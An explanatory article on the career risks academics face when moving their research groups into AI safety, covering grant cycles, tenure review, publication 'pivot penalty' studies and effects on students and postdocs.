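# Career risks for academics who move their research groups into AI safety

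## What does an academic put at risk by moving a lab into AI safety?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and to prevent serious harm from them. It includes alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. Companies and nonprofits now do much of this work, but some of it happens in universities, and some of the people doing it there came from other parts of computer science. For example, a professor known for computer vision might turn her own research, or her whole group's, towards safety. Researchers who study scientific careers call a lasting change of main topic a pivot.

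An academic who moves a lab into AI safety risks tenure, grants, the goodwill of reviewers, and good jobs for the group's students and postdocs. A change of topic can affect these because of how academic groups are funded.

### How a machine learning group runs

A principal investigator (PI) leads a research group and is responsible for its grants. In machine learning, the PI is usually a professor with a handful of PhD students and perhaps one or two postdocs, who already have doctorates and work on short contracts, often of one to three years. The university pays most of the PI's salary. Nearly everything else, including stipends, tuition, computing and travel, is paid for by grants that last two to five years, after the university takes a share for buildings and administration, called indirect costs.

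A computing grant often ends before the PhD student it supports has finished. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a good deal of American computing research. Under its broad call for proposals, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), a typical project lasts three to four years at $150,000 to $250,000 a year, with a ceiling of $1 million. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a set of tables from NCSES, the NSF's statistics centre, puts the median time from the start of the doctoral programme at 5.7 years for people who earned US computer science doctorates in 2024. A four-year grant that starts when a student arrives therefore runs out some 20 months before the typical student finishes, and the principal investigator (PI) has to win another before then. The Future CoRe call also limits each person to two of its proposals in any twelve months,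 so a PI can't make up for poor odds by submitting many.

PIs justify their funding with papers. Machine learning researchers send their best work to a few large annual conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose proceedings consist of archival papers, meaning peer-reviewed papers on permanent record. Most papers at the smaller workshops around these conferences are not archival. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports 5,286 main-track papers at NeurIPS in 2025, up from 1,898 in 2020. A researcher interviewed for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) described PhD students publishing about three papers a year.

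Moving a lab into AI safety can also put the PI's own job at risk. A new professor often starts on the tenure track, a fixed-term post that ends in either a permanent position or dismissal. The period before that decision, called the tenure clock, is commonly about six years in the United States. A committee then reviews the professor's publications, grants, teaching and service, along with external letters, which are confidential assessments by senior researchers at other universities. Henley, a former computer science professor, remembers the post as "supreme freedom" to work on whatever he wanted, as long as he met the requirements for funding, publications and service. On paper, then, an untenured professor is free to take up AI safety, but it can be hard to keep meeting those requirements while doing it.

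### Three distances of move

How much a lab must change its research to move into AI safety depends on how the field is defined. Silva counts only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and puts robustness and explanation for narrower systems in a separate class. By that definition, safety papers at ten conferences rose from 34 (0.5% of papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Roytburg and Miller's earlier classification of many of the same conferences also includes robustness and explainability. A group that studies why image classifiers fail on unusual photographs is therefore already doing safety research under Roytburg and Miller's definition, but not under Silva's.

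Because of that ambiguity, the smallest move a group can make is to relabel its work. It keeps its methods and its literature and starts to describe its robustness or interpretability work (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model) as safety. This puts very little at risk, since the same reviewers see much the same papers, but people may not believe the label. In a forum debate on the post *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter predicted that a university given money for a safety professorship would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and "shoehorn" the right words into press releases and CVs. Academics also relabel in the opposite direction. Early in their career, one interviewee in the social-impact study hid fieldwork inside an "applications" section to get papers accepted.

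A PI can add a safety strand by starting one or two students on a safety question while the rest of the group continues the old agenda, which keeps bringing in funding. The strand can be cheap. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of a purely computational paper at under a thousand dollars, which must exclude salaries. But the PI cannot redirect an existing grant to the new topic without telling the funder. NSF grantees, for example, need prior written approval for any significant change in a project or its direction, according to *RPPR Screenshots and Instructions*, the agency's guide to progress reports. The students' time on the new strand has to fit the old grant's purpose or be paid for from another source.

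The largest move is a full pivot, which replaces the group's whole agenda. The PI stops taking students for the old topic, applies to different funders and sends papers to reviewers who have never heard of the group. The risk depends heavily on the new subject. In Silva's count, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers, and all three are close to ordinary machine learning. Control of untrusted systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk are closer to the field's most serious concerns, but together they account for 28 of 69,290 papers over six years. That number understates how much of this work exists, because much of it comes out as company reports, preprints and forum posts. It is still a fair guide to how few other researchers publish on these subjects in the proceedings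 that a tenure committee recognises.

### The four risks, and one rejected paper

The tenure risk is that the committee or the letter-writers find the new record too thin, or too hard to categorize, for a permanent post. The grant risk is that the funder of the old work does not renew and no funder of the new work replaces it. The reception risk is that reviewers mark a paper down because they distrust the topic or because the group, being new to it, has missed what researchers in the field take for granted. The placement risk is that the group's students and postdocs get worse jobs when they leave than they would have if the group had not moved.

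Each of these risks worsens the others, which is easy to miss because people tend to list them separately. Suppose a professor in the fourth year of her tenure track, with a background in computer vision, supervises a third-year student on the group's first paper about deception in language models. They submit it in May, and it is rejected in September. One reviewer doubts that the threat is realistic, and another asks for comparisons with methods the group had not come across. They revise the paper, submit it to another conference in January, and have it accepted that May. This is an ordinary outcome, since the big conferences reject most submissions, but it has taken a year.

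During that year, a progress report is due on the grant that pays the student. The agency uses it to judge whether the project is making satisfactory progress, and the professor has no paper to list for the student's work. Then she applies for her next grant. A template from Rider University (2024) reproduces the relevant NSF rule, which requires anyone with a current award, or one that ended in the past five years, to describe its results so that reviewers can assess the earlier work. The form in University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Results from Prior NSF Support* has a line for publications from the award and, for renewals, another for how the finished work relates to the proposed work. The panel sees a short list of papers, mostly about vision, in an application for money to study deception. Because the rule covers awards that ended in the past five years, the short list will appear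 in her later applications too.

If the grant lapses, the student may have to teach for a stipend, which slows the thesis. Whether or not it lapses, the student applies for jobs with one fewer paper than competing applicants. Papers may also matter more for getting those jobs than they did recently. NCSES reports that among new US doctorates in computing with definite commitments, the share going to postdoc positions rose by 6 to 8 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while the share going to industry has fallen across science and engineering since at least 2022.

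Moving a lab into AI safety can lead to a late paper, a grant that isn't renewed and a student without a good post, and all three reach the tenure file at about the same time. The committee may well read them as separate weaknesses, even though the move caused them all. Good applicants also look at where a group's alumni went, so weak placement makes it harder to recruit them and to write the next papers.

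A second grant stops this chain of setbacks. So does a second paper on the old topic, which is the main advantage of adding a safety strand over replacing all of the group's work. Money from the funders that have entered the field since 2022 can also stop it, if the group can get it. An ordinary rejection is enough to start the chain, even without prejudice against safety work, though reviewers who dislike the field would make that first step more likely.

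### Who carries which risk

A tenured professor who moves her lab into AI safety keeps her salary, but she can lose grants, and with them the group, as well as standing among colleagues who preferred her old work. An untenured professor risks all of these and her salary too, and a year's delay uses up perhaps a sixth of the time she has to earn tenure.

In a study of scientists in general, *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) found that frequent switching in the first 12 years of a career is associated with low overall productivity, while frequent switching later is associated with high productivity. Papers by frequent switchers drew fewer citations on average at every career stage. These are correlations, and the later-career result may only mean that people with large, productive groups find it easier to switch. Even then, a junior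 professor would have a reason not to copy them.

Postdocs have the least time to absorb a delay. The year lost in the invented case above is half of a two-year contract, and the postdoc will be applying for faculty posts before the paper appears. But a postdoc can change topic by changing employer, without having to bring a group along. Postdocs who join an established safety group also face much less risk that their work will be poorly received than those whose PI is learning the field at the same time.

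When an adviser moves a lab into AI safety, the students already in it bear a risk they didn't choose. A student who joined to work on computer vision may be halfway through her thesis, and the adviser's contacts who would read her papers sympathetically and hire her are in the old field. *Studying People to Study AI* covers research with human participants in AI safety and ethics, not changes of topic, but its survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17 are relevant. Bo and colleagues conclude that institutional constraints fall heaviest on junior researchers, who depend most on their immediate surroundings. One PhD student could not interest an adviser in the social side of AI and had settled on including it unannounced in what would look like an ordinary AI thesis. When a whole lab changes topic, it is the adviser who wants the new direction, but the student is just as dependent on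 the adviser.

Contacts in a field seem to matter even before a PhD begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies doctoral applicants who change discipline, without focusing on AI. These applicants do worse at admission, and those who enrol are less likely to graduate. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline appears to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. A PI who has just moved into AI safety cannot yet write such a letter for her students.

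### Before 2022

For most of the field's history, few universities had a safety group. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, was an exception. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion, but calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments today.

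Krueger's *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), an online essay he wrote soon after getting a tenure-track post at Cambridge, argues that someone worried about existential risk from AI should prefer academia to a company. He estimated that a professor can train about ten new researchers in five years, while someone in industry can train about three. He also argued that professors can speak more freely, are harder to dismiss as a company's mouthpiece, and have much better job security with tenure than a technology firm offers. He acknowledged that industry has more resources and is closer to the decisions that matter, and he thought the choice depended largely on how soon one expects AI of human level or beyond. He thought academia was a clear win within five to ten years, but that someone confident such systems would arrive sooner should lean towards industry.

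One reader objected that a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is very hard to get, so the two paths do not offer equal odds. Another replied that a candidate who misses can take a company research post instead and lose little. Krueger said his own cut-off would have been between the top 50 and the top 100 universities. A third reader worried that in language processing, where the strongest work needed large models, safety-minded professors might do little important work themselves and mainly supply graduates to company labs.

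Krueger's essay is incomplete evidence on career risk because he was choosing between job offers and had no lab to move. He had no students halfway through theses on another subject and no reputation in an older field to risk, and he does not discuss how reviewers or grant panels would treat the work. His point about timelines still applies, because a professor who expects the world to change beyond recognition before her tenure decision has little reason to fear it.

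### What evidence there is

No known study follows academics who moved a lab into AI safety and records what happened to their tenure cases, grants or students. The nearest bibliometric studies track other moves and do not single out researchers who went into safety. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) identifies authors who move into AI from computer systems and theory. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) follows language-processing researchers who change conferences, and finds that their topics shifted more than those of colleagues who stayed.

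Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning researchers into AI safety, came closer to the right people. It held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding. Of the 52% who gave feedback right after the call, 78%, or roughly 125 people, said it had sped up their involvement in safety. When a reader asked whether anyone had tracked career changes or publications, Arkose cited privacy and offered only an anonymous six-month survey. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with experienced professionals from technology, policy, law and similar fields, 13 of whom called the move the most complicated career transition they had made. They were changing employers and often professions, but they weren't moving a research group with them.

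The remaining evidence consists of surveys of safety researchers about neighbouring problems, counts of accepted conference papers, grant rules, first-hand accounts, and large studies of scientists in general. The general studies have by far the most data and are the source of the idea of a pivot penalty, which is that the further researchers move from their past work, the worse their new work tends to fare. These studies mostly measure papers and citations. Someone who changed topic, missed tenure and left for a company may stop publishing, and their publication record would then look the same as that of someone who left science for a better job.

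## How much does a change of research direction usually cost a scientist?

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin et al., *Nature*, 2025) analyzed citations to 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and found that, in nearly every field, papers tend to be cited less the further scientists move from their previous work. The study covered scientists in general, so the size of this penalty for a machine learning group that takes up AI safety is partly a guess.

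### How far is a move?

Hill and colleagues judge how far a paper has moved by the journals it cites. For each author, they count the citations to every journal over the previous three years, then do the same for the new paper. This gives two lists of numbers, A and B, with one entry for each of 40,225 journals. Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, a standard measure of how alike two sets of proportions are:

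pivot size = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum, across all journals, of the two counts for each journal multiplied together. |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in A, and |B| is the same for B. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a machine learning researcher's recent papers contain 50 citations to NeurIPS, 30 to ICML and 20 to ICLR. Her next paper has 40 to NeurIPS, 20 to ICML, 30 to ICLR and 10 to a venue she has never cited. Multiplying the old and new counts for each venue and adding the results gives 2,000 + 600 + 600 = 3,200. The lengths of the two citation vectors are about 61.6 for her recent papers (|A|) and 54.8 for the new one (|B|), and their product is about 3,376. Dividing 3,200 by 3,376 gives a similarity of about 0.95, so the pivot size is about 0.05.

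Now suppose she writes about a more distant topic. The new paper has 10 citations to NeurIPS and 40, 30 and 20 to three venues that are new to her. Only NeurIPS appears in both lists, so A · B is 500. The similarity drops to 0.15, and the pivot size is about 0.85.

When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivot sizes. If the researcher in the example wrote her distant paper with a safety specialist whose own pivot size was 0.1, the paper would score just under 0.5, roughly the average for all papers. The average rises to about 0.7 when scientists publish in a new broad field. The database has 22 broad fields, one of which covers all of computing, so a count of field changes would miss a vision researcher's move into AI safety.

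Pivot size is measured separately for each paper. A scientist can score 0.9 on a side project and return immediately to her old subject, so the penalty reflects many brief detours as well as lasting changes of direction.

### How much worse do distant papers do?

A paper counts as a hit if it ranks in the top 5% by citations among papers from the same field and year, so the average hit rate is 5%. The hit rate is 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% for papers with the largest.

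Most scientists write few or no hit papers, so the averages are probably a better guide for them. In the same data, papers with the smallest pivots receive about 30% more citations than the mean for their field and year, while those with the largest receive about 55% fewer. The typical paper is at the 58th percentile for the smallest pivots and the 36th for the largest. Of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, 93.5% show a penalty for larger pivots, and in 88.2% the penalty has grown steeper over time.

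Papers far from a scientist's earlier work are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, while those with the largest pivots were published about 35% less often. An unpublished paper cannot become a hit in these data, so the lower publication rate compounds the lower hit rate. If 2.2% of the published papers with the largest pivots become hits, only about 1.4% of all manuscripts with the largest pivots do. The paper's supplement describes the drop in publication as two thirds, but its figures imply one third.

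For a PhD student, the publication figure is probably the more worrying one, because a missing paper hurts a job application more than a paper that few people cite.

### Is it the move, or the people who move?

Scientists who move far may differ from those who stay put. For example, someone whose work is going badly has more reason to leave it, and would have written fewer hits anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each scientist's papers with the same scientist's other papers. In that comparison, the hit rate is about 2.1 points higher for the smallest pivots and about 1.8 points lower for the largest, a gap of 3.9 points. The gap across all papers is 5.2 points.

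Other versions of this test shrink the penalty further. In a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, comparing papers by the same person cuts the estimated penalty by 45%. Comparing papers by the same person in the same journal cuts the remaining penalty by another quarter, perhaps because papers far from a scientist's earlier work tend to appear in journals with fewer readers. These smaller numbers are more relevant to an academic deciding whether to move, since the headline figures partly reflect who chooses to move.

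Even a comparison within one career doesn't prove that the move caused the harm, because people may move at bad moments. Hill and colleagues therefore studied an outside event that pushed scientists to move, the retraction of a paper they had cited but not written. They started with 13,455 retracted papers, and their control group had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the pivot size of scientists who had cited the paper repeatedly rose by 0.037 more than the control group's, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points more.

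This supports the idea that changing direction is itself harmful, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Scaling the result up to a complete change of literature, from a pivot size of 0 to 1, implies a loss of 19 percentage points, more than four times the estimate from comparing scientists with themselves. When Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 843 psychologists who had built on findings that later failed to replicate, the implied loss was 112 points, which is impossible for a percentage, though the margin of error is very wide.

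The most likely explanation is that a retraction or failed replication can also make these scientists' whole line of work look unreliable, so the estimated effect of moving includes that damage. Most academics who take up AI safety are drawn to a new subject rather than leaving a discredited one.

### COVID-19 as a precedent

The pandemic is the closest analogue to a sudden, urgent topic that draws in researchers from many fields. Hill and colleagues collected about 95,500 papers from 2020 with COVID-19 or a related term in the title or abstract. Because the papers were too new to have many citations, they judged each one by its journal's hit rate between 2000 and 2019.

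COVID-19 papers did better on this measure than other papers that had moved equally far, so the topic itself helped. But their authors had also moved further than usual, which offset most of that advantage. One author, with a pivot size of 0.95, went from writing about crime statistics to forecasting the epidemic. Another, at 0.51, had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza. A third, at 0.18, had already studied a related coronavirus in camels. In AI safety, an interpretability group that starts to describe its work as safety resembles the camel researcher, and a learning theorist who takes up biological risk resembles the crime statistician.

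The penalty was less widespread among COVID-19 papers, appearing in 59.5% of 111 fields, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers that year. Some of this difference is surely noise, because a field needed only 20 papers to be counted. Editors could also have cared less about an author's research background during the crisis.

The premium for COVID-19 papers may not carry over to AI safety, for two reasons. In more than 80% of fields, the people who wrote about COVID-19 were older and had stronger citation records than those who didn't, which may explain part of the premium. Journal editors were also eager for COVID-19 papers in 2020, and machine learning conference reviewers may not be as eager for papers on deceptive models. Hill and colleagues have no data on whether safety papers get a similar premium.

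### Do help, money or seniority remove the penalty?

Scientists who change direction can bring in people who know the new field, but papers further from their authors' earlier work still did worse in both small and large teams, with or without new colleagues. COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was normal in their field, an increase of 28%, and their authors worked with new colleagues unusually often. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors did write papers of higher impact.

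Papers that acknowledged a grant showed the penalty too, so funding alone doesn't make up for being new to a subject. The share of papers that acknowledge a grant also falls steadily as pivot size grows, and COVID-19 papers acknowledged one less often at every pivot size. Hill and colleagues think this is natural, since grants support particular agendas. It means that principal investigators tend to make their most distant moves without grant money.

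An old grant can support a scientist during a change of field if the funder is relaxed about it. In a 2024 Physics Today article on mid-career moves, Abbott, a particle physicist who went into neuroscience, recalls arriving with no grants, no students and no reputation. The neuroscientist Marder mentored him, and publishing with her gave him legitimacy. He told the US Department of Energy, which funded his physics, what he was doing, and by his account it "looked the other way" until he won a neuroscience grant. Abbott is one of the people whose move succeeded, and NSF grantees, who need written approval to change direction, shouldn't count on the same treatment.

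In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists respond when an agency offers money for research on a stated subject. He found that it takes a substantial amount of expected funding to get a scientist to shift direction even slightly, but that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. His evidence is biomedical. A machine learning group may be cheaper to redirect because it mostly needs new knowledge, whereas a biologist who changes subject may need new instruments and animals.

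Career stage makes less difference than one might expect. At each of three career stages, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, including only scientists who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. Going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the hit rate by 5.0 points in the first three years after a scientist's first publication, by 3.7 points in years four to nine, and by 3.1 points after that. These differences are uncertain because the samples are small and the margins of error overlap. Across all scientists, and without the comparison within careers, the penalty gets slightly worse with age. So the data don't show that senior professors avoid the penalty. Their main advantage over postdocs is that their careers can survive more poorly received papers.

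### One long jump or many short ones

Other researchers have counted how often scientists change topic, and their results can seem to contradict Hill's. Zeng and colleagues' negative results for early-career switching are about how likely a scientist's next paper is to be on a different topic from the current one.

*Become a better you* (2021) criticises this measure for depending only on pairs of papers. A scientist who changes subject at her ninth paper and never goes back has switched only once, so she gets a very low score although her research has changed completely, while someone who alternates between two familiar topics gets a high one. A professor who moved her whole lab into AI safety and stayed there would therefore score very low. Zeng's warning to junior scientists applies more naturally to a lab that continues its old research alongside safety work.

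Studies that look at the change in direction itself are more encouraging. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes work by Jia and colleagues that links a change of direction to higher impact. The article leaves open whether scientists move because they have spotted a promising idea in another field, or move first and then look for one. If they mostly move because they already have a good idea, a professor who moves without one can't expect the same result.

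Distance seems to matter in these studies as well. *Switch more with shorter moves* draws on 31.8 million papers in biomedicine, physics and chemistry. It finds that scientists who switch topics often, but each time to a nearby one, later do notably better than others. Those who change from rare, distant switches to this pattern also improve considerably. The data don't include computer science, and scientists who can make many small moves may simply be good at finding problems. Still, the finding fits with Hill's result, because short moves do little harm under both approaches.

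Switching may also have benefits that don't show up in citations. *What's the best way to change research fields*, a careers feature in Nature (2026), opens with a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists. According to a summary of the feature, the study found that people who change topics introduce novel ideas and draw together different perspectives. This is a correlation, like most results in this literature, and it is compatible with a citation penalty. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots tend to combine journals that other papers seldom cite together. These papers also tend to lack the grounding in conventional combinations that highly cited papers usually have, so they can be original and still be cited little.

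### How well does this carry over to AI safety?

The main citation results stop in 2015, before machine learning conferences grew to their present size and before most safety papers were written. Some of the supporting analyses run to 2019 or 2020, but none covers the years since 2022. The data therefore can't show whether the penalty, which had grown for decades, has kept growing, or whether a fast-expanding subject penalizes newcomers less than an established one.

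The measure also works poorly for machine learning, because publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. The researcher in the first example scored 0.05 for her near move. If her earlier citations to each conference were split evenly between the 2021 and 2022 proceedings, and those in her new paper between 2022 and 2023, only the 2022 proceedings would overlap. Her pivot size would rise to about 0.53, though her subject had barely changed.

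Hill and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their supplement to explain why the three largest of the ten fields that show no penalty are all in computing (distributed computing, computer hardware and a miscellaneous category). They suggest that ordinary papers look like big moves because proceedings start and stop, and that some of those papers are important new work. The larger computing fields do show the usual penalty. If the measure is noisy there, the true penalty for distance could well be bigger than the estimate.

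Preprints may distort the measure the other way. The database treats a preprint series as a venue, so citations to very different work on arXiv, the server that machine learning researchers use, could all count as citations to the same place. If half of the references in the far-move example went to arXiv both before and after the move, the pivot size would fall from 0.85 to about 0.22. Since much safety research appears only as preprints, a large move into the field could look small.

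Some of these doubts came up before the paper appeared in Nature, when The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had one evaluator assess an earlier draft. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) quote the evaluator's praise for the draft's strong data and broad applicability. The evaluator worried about the use of journals rather than fields, changes in what journals prefer, the timing of rewards, and too little attention to the benefits of pivoting.

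The published version answers the first concern well, because the penalty remained when Hill and colleagues used 154 fields of research instead of journals. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out, although the penalty also appears when comparing papers by the same author in the same journal. The penalty is much the same after two, five and ten years of citations, so slow recognition of individual papers doesn't explain it. But the reward for a pivot may come through later papers, once the author knows the new field, and counting the first paper's citations for longer doesn't test for that.

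The study leaves open how pivots work out in the long run. Because the comparison goes back only three years, a lasting move soon stops counting as a pivot. Suppose the researcher in the example keeps working on her distant subject until half of her references from the past three years come from papers on it. If her next paper has the same references that once scored 0.85, it now scores 0.28. The penalty therefore applies mostly when a researcher enters a new field. A lab might be cited less on two or three papers and then recover, or newcomers could remain at a disadvantage for years.

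It is also hard to infer career effects from citations. Hill and colleagues include only researchers with at least five papers, which leaves out many students who tried a new subject and gave up. For someone who publishes ten papers before a tenure decision, a drop in hit rate from 5% to 3% means 0.3 expected hits instead of 0.5, and most people with either record would have no hit at all. For them, a year lost to learning the new field, or a paper that never gets published, could easily matter more.

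## How does the move look in a tenure case?

A slow year or an unpublished paper does the most damage just before a tenure review. In the United States, the review usually starts in a professor's fifth or sixth year. Reviewers read the professor's file and external letters, the department votes, and then college and university committees decide. Moving a lab into AI safety can hurt the case at any of these stages and help it at most of them, and the effect depends a good deal on when the professor moved.

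### The file

A professor puts together most of her own tenure file. Under University of South Carolina's *Tenure and Promotion Criteria and Procedures* (2019), candidates in computer science supply everything except the external letters and the summary of their teaching evaluations. The astrophysicist Meg Urry told Physics Today for *When tenure fails* (2023) that most top universities look at publications, citations, teaching evaluations, letters, prizes, invited talks and grant money. A recent change of topic can weaken nearly all of these except the teaching evaluations.

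A record split between two fields can be as awkward in a tenure case as a gap in output. American University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023) require computer scientists to show an established research programme and a clear trajectory for future work. Eight papers on vision followed by two on deceptive language models don't show that unless the candidate can explain the connection. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments, recommends in Friedman and Schneider's *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (2015) that committees judge a candidate on her three to five most important works. This makes a thin record less of a problem, but a professor who has just moved must choose between strong papers from a programme she has abandoned and new ones that few people have had time to cite.

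Moving can also help a tenure case. Boston University's *Expectations for Successful Candidates for Tenure in Computer Science* (2022) includes independence from doctoral and postdoctoral mentors, and Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* calls for research that goes beyond the dissertation. A professor who has left her adviser's subject can easily meet both requirements. If she moved early enough for most of her papers to be about safety, she also has a clear research identity, which is hard to establish in a crowded area like computer vision.

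### Preprints, software, policy work and money

Departments differ in how much credit they give for preprints, software and advice to governments. American University counts preprints but lists them with non-refereed publications, where citations can serve as evidence of impact. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the CRA's current advice, accepts that people in fast-moving areas may need to share work before peer review. It also warns that preprints make it easier to build an impressive-looking record out of dubious work. A tenure committee could take either view of a safety group known mainly for one influential preprint. The guidance also calls a venue's reputation a useful but not definitive sign of quality, which should help candidates whose new topic has no agreed top conference.

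Software and benchmarks count toward tenure in many departments, with conditions. Boston University accepts major software, particularly if external evaluators regard it as a contribution and it accompanies papers at leading venues. At American University, candidates should show that an artifact is better than what existed before. That may be difficult for the first test of a newly described danger, because there is no earlier test to compare it with. Amato and colleagues note that a widely downloaded program may contain no significant intellectual contribution, so they want experts to judge its contribution.

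The criteria give policy work less weight. American University gives credit when outside organisations choose a professor as an expert for research-related projects, and for research that reaches the general public. The same CRA group's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) lists law briefs among the ways to share research. But Saint Louis University judges interdisciplinary work by the quality and significance of its computer science component. A paper on AI regulation written with lawyers might earn a computer scientist very little credit there, even if it influenced a law.

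New money for safety research can strengthen a tenure case, though not in every department. Boston University expects successful candidates to lead at least one federally funded project as PI, and a grant from a foundation or company wouldn't meet that requirement. American University asks only for evidence that the candidate applied for suitable outside funding and received competitive reviews, so a good proposal that narrowly failed still helps. The CRA group says industry grants and gifts can provide validation as well as support. Professors who plan to pay for a safety lab with private money should find out how their department counts it.

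### Letters and votes

A recent move may do the most harm in the external letters, because the people who know the candidate best often know only her old work. A vision researcher can praise her vision papers but may say little about the past two years, while a safety researcher who can judge the recent papers may never have met her. Even if neither writer is hostile, the two letters can leave a committee unsure what she is known for.

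Many of the people best placed to assess safety work are at companies and nonprofits. Amato and colleagues recommend including evaluators from all sectors and say researchers at industry and government labs may be uniquely qualified to review faculty. The CRA can't require universities to follow that advice. A department that accepts letters only from professors has few writers to choose from on a subject such as AI deception.

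When colleagues vote on tenure, they also decide whether they want the candidate's subject. Physics Today reports that a tenure bid can fail because a department has lost interest in a subfield, even one it hired the candidate to build up. The physicist David Meltzer went to Iowa State University to set up research on physics education, and the university denied him tenure in 2004. He blames second thoughts about the subject and "a personal element". AI safety could be in a similar position in a department where one enthusiastic chair made the hire. But a department has a reason to keep its only AI safety professor if students are asking for safety courses and funders are paying for the work.

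When an outside body pays for an assistant professor's post, the department may accept the free teaching and then deny the professor tenure when it would have to start paying the salary itself. The glaciologist Derrick Lampkin suspects that this happened to him at the University of Maryland. A professor whose post depends on an AI safety donor should ask early who will pay the salary after tenure.

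The college and university committees include people from outside computing, who may know nothing about AI safety. According to *Ten Simple Rules for Recognizing Data and Software Contributions*, assessments of those contributions depend as much on committee members' backgrounds as on the guidelines. Departments can help by explaining their field, as Swarthmore's computer scientists do by sending the college's committee a CRA article on how their field publishes. A professor who has moved into AI safety needs the same kind of explanation for the change, or the committee may see only a drop in papers.

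### How often do assistant professors get tenure?

Deborah Kaminski and Cheryl Geisler followed 2,966 assistant professors in science and engineering at 14 US universities. In *Do Men and Women Have Equal Prospects in Science?*, Kaminski says that the data covered 1990 to 2009 and that 64.2% were promoted to associate professor at the same institution. That promotion usually comes with tenure.

Newer figures from one university are similar. *Tenure Outcomes for Assistant Professors by Gender and Race* (University of Michigan ADVANCE Program, 2026) covers every field. Of the 630 assistant professors hired in the academic years 2003 to 2007, 59% had tenure within ten years, as did 73% of the 565 hired from 2008 to 2012. Those who got tenure spent an average of 6.06 years as assistant professors.

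People who left for any reason, including a better job, count as untenured in the Michigan figures. Companies hire professors away in machine learning, so a low tenure rate there need not mean many failed tenure cases. The newest Michigan cohort started before the current AI boom. Neither study separates people who changed topic from people who didn't.

Tenure success rates are much higher when they count only professors who reach a review, partly because some who expect to fail leave beforehand. The astronomer David Helfand puts Columbia's rate at 96%, and the rate at the University of Arizona's College of Science was above 90% between 2008 and 2019. Over ten years, Penn State's physics department gave tenure to nine people and denied nobody, but it "gently" urged two assistant professors to move on. A professor whose move into AI safety goes badly will therefore probably hear from the chair,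 a year or two before any vote, that tenure is unlikely.

Urry thinks 5 to 10% of candidates are so good they must get tenure, a similar share haven't produced enough, and the rest could go either way. If she is right, a move will seldom keep an outstanding candidate from getting tenure, but it could easily decide the outcome for an ordinary one. Her estimate is an impression from physics and astronomy, and it is hard to reconcile with tenure success rates above 90% unless departments steer most doubtful candidates out before the tenure decision.

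### A two-year dip on a six-year clock

An invented example shows why the timing of a move matters. Suppose a professor's lab would normally publish two papers in each of its first two years, three in the third, and four in each of the next two. The tenure file closes after year five, and the reviewers read it in year six. A move into AI safety halves the lab's output for two years, after which it recovers completely.

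| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Papers in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No move | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Move at the start of year 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Move at the start of year 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The early move means two fewer papers and the late one four fewer, because a new lab publishes less to begin with. A rising baseline of publication output is realistic. Tripodi and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) traced more than 12,000 US faculty members in 15 disciplines and found that publication rates typically climb sharply on the tenure track and peak just before tenure. A professor who moves in year 4 slows down when most of the people she will be compared with are speeding up.

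The timing of the move also changes the tenure file. If the professor moved in year 1, she can choose her best five papers from four or five years of safety work, and some of them will have had time to attract citations. Her senior students will have started on safety and should be publishing, which Boston University expects at this stage. If she moved in year 4, at most four of her 11 papers are about safety, none is more than two years old, and the letter requests go out at her lowest point. Her senior students are also halfway through theses on the old subject.

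The danger for an early mover is the reappointment review, which often comes after three years, when she would have five papers instead of seven. Friedman and Schneider advise reviewers at this stage to accept that good work can take two or three years to appear, and to consider prototypes, work in progress and papers under revision. A department that follows this advice should forgive her slow start, but one that judges her by the number of papers may not.

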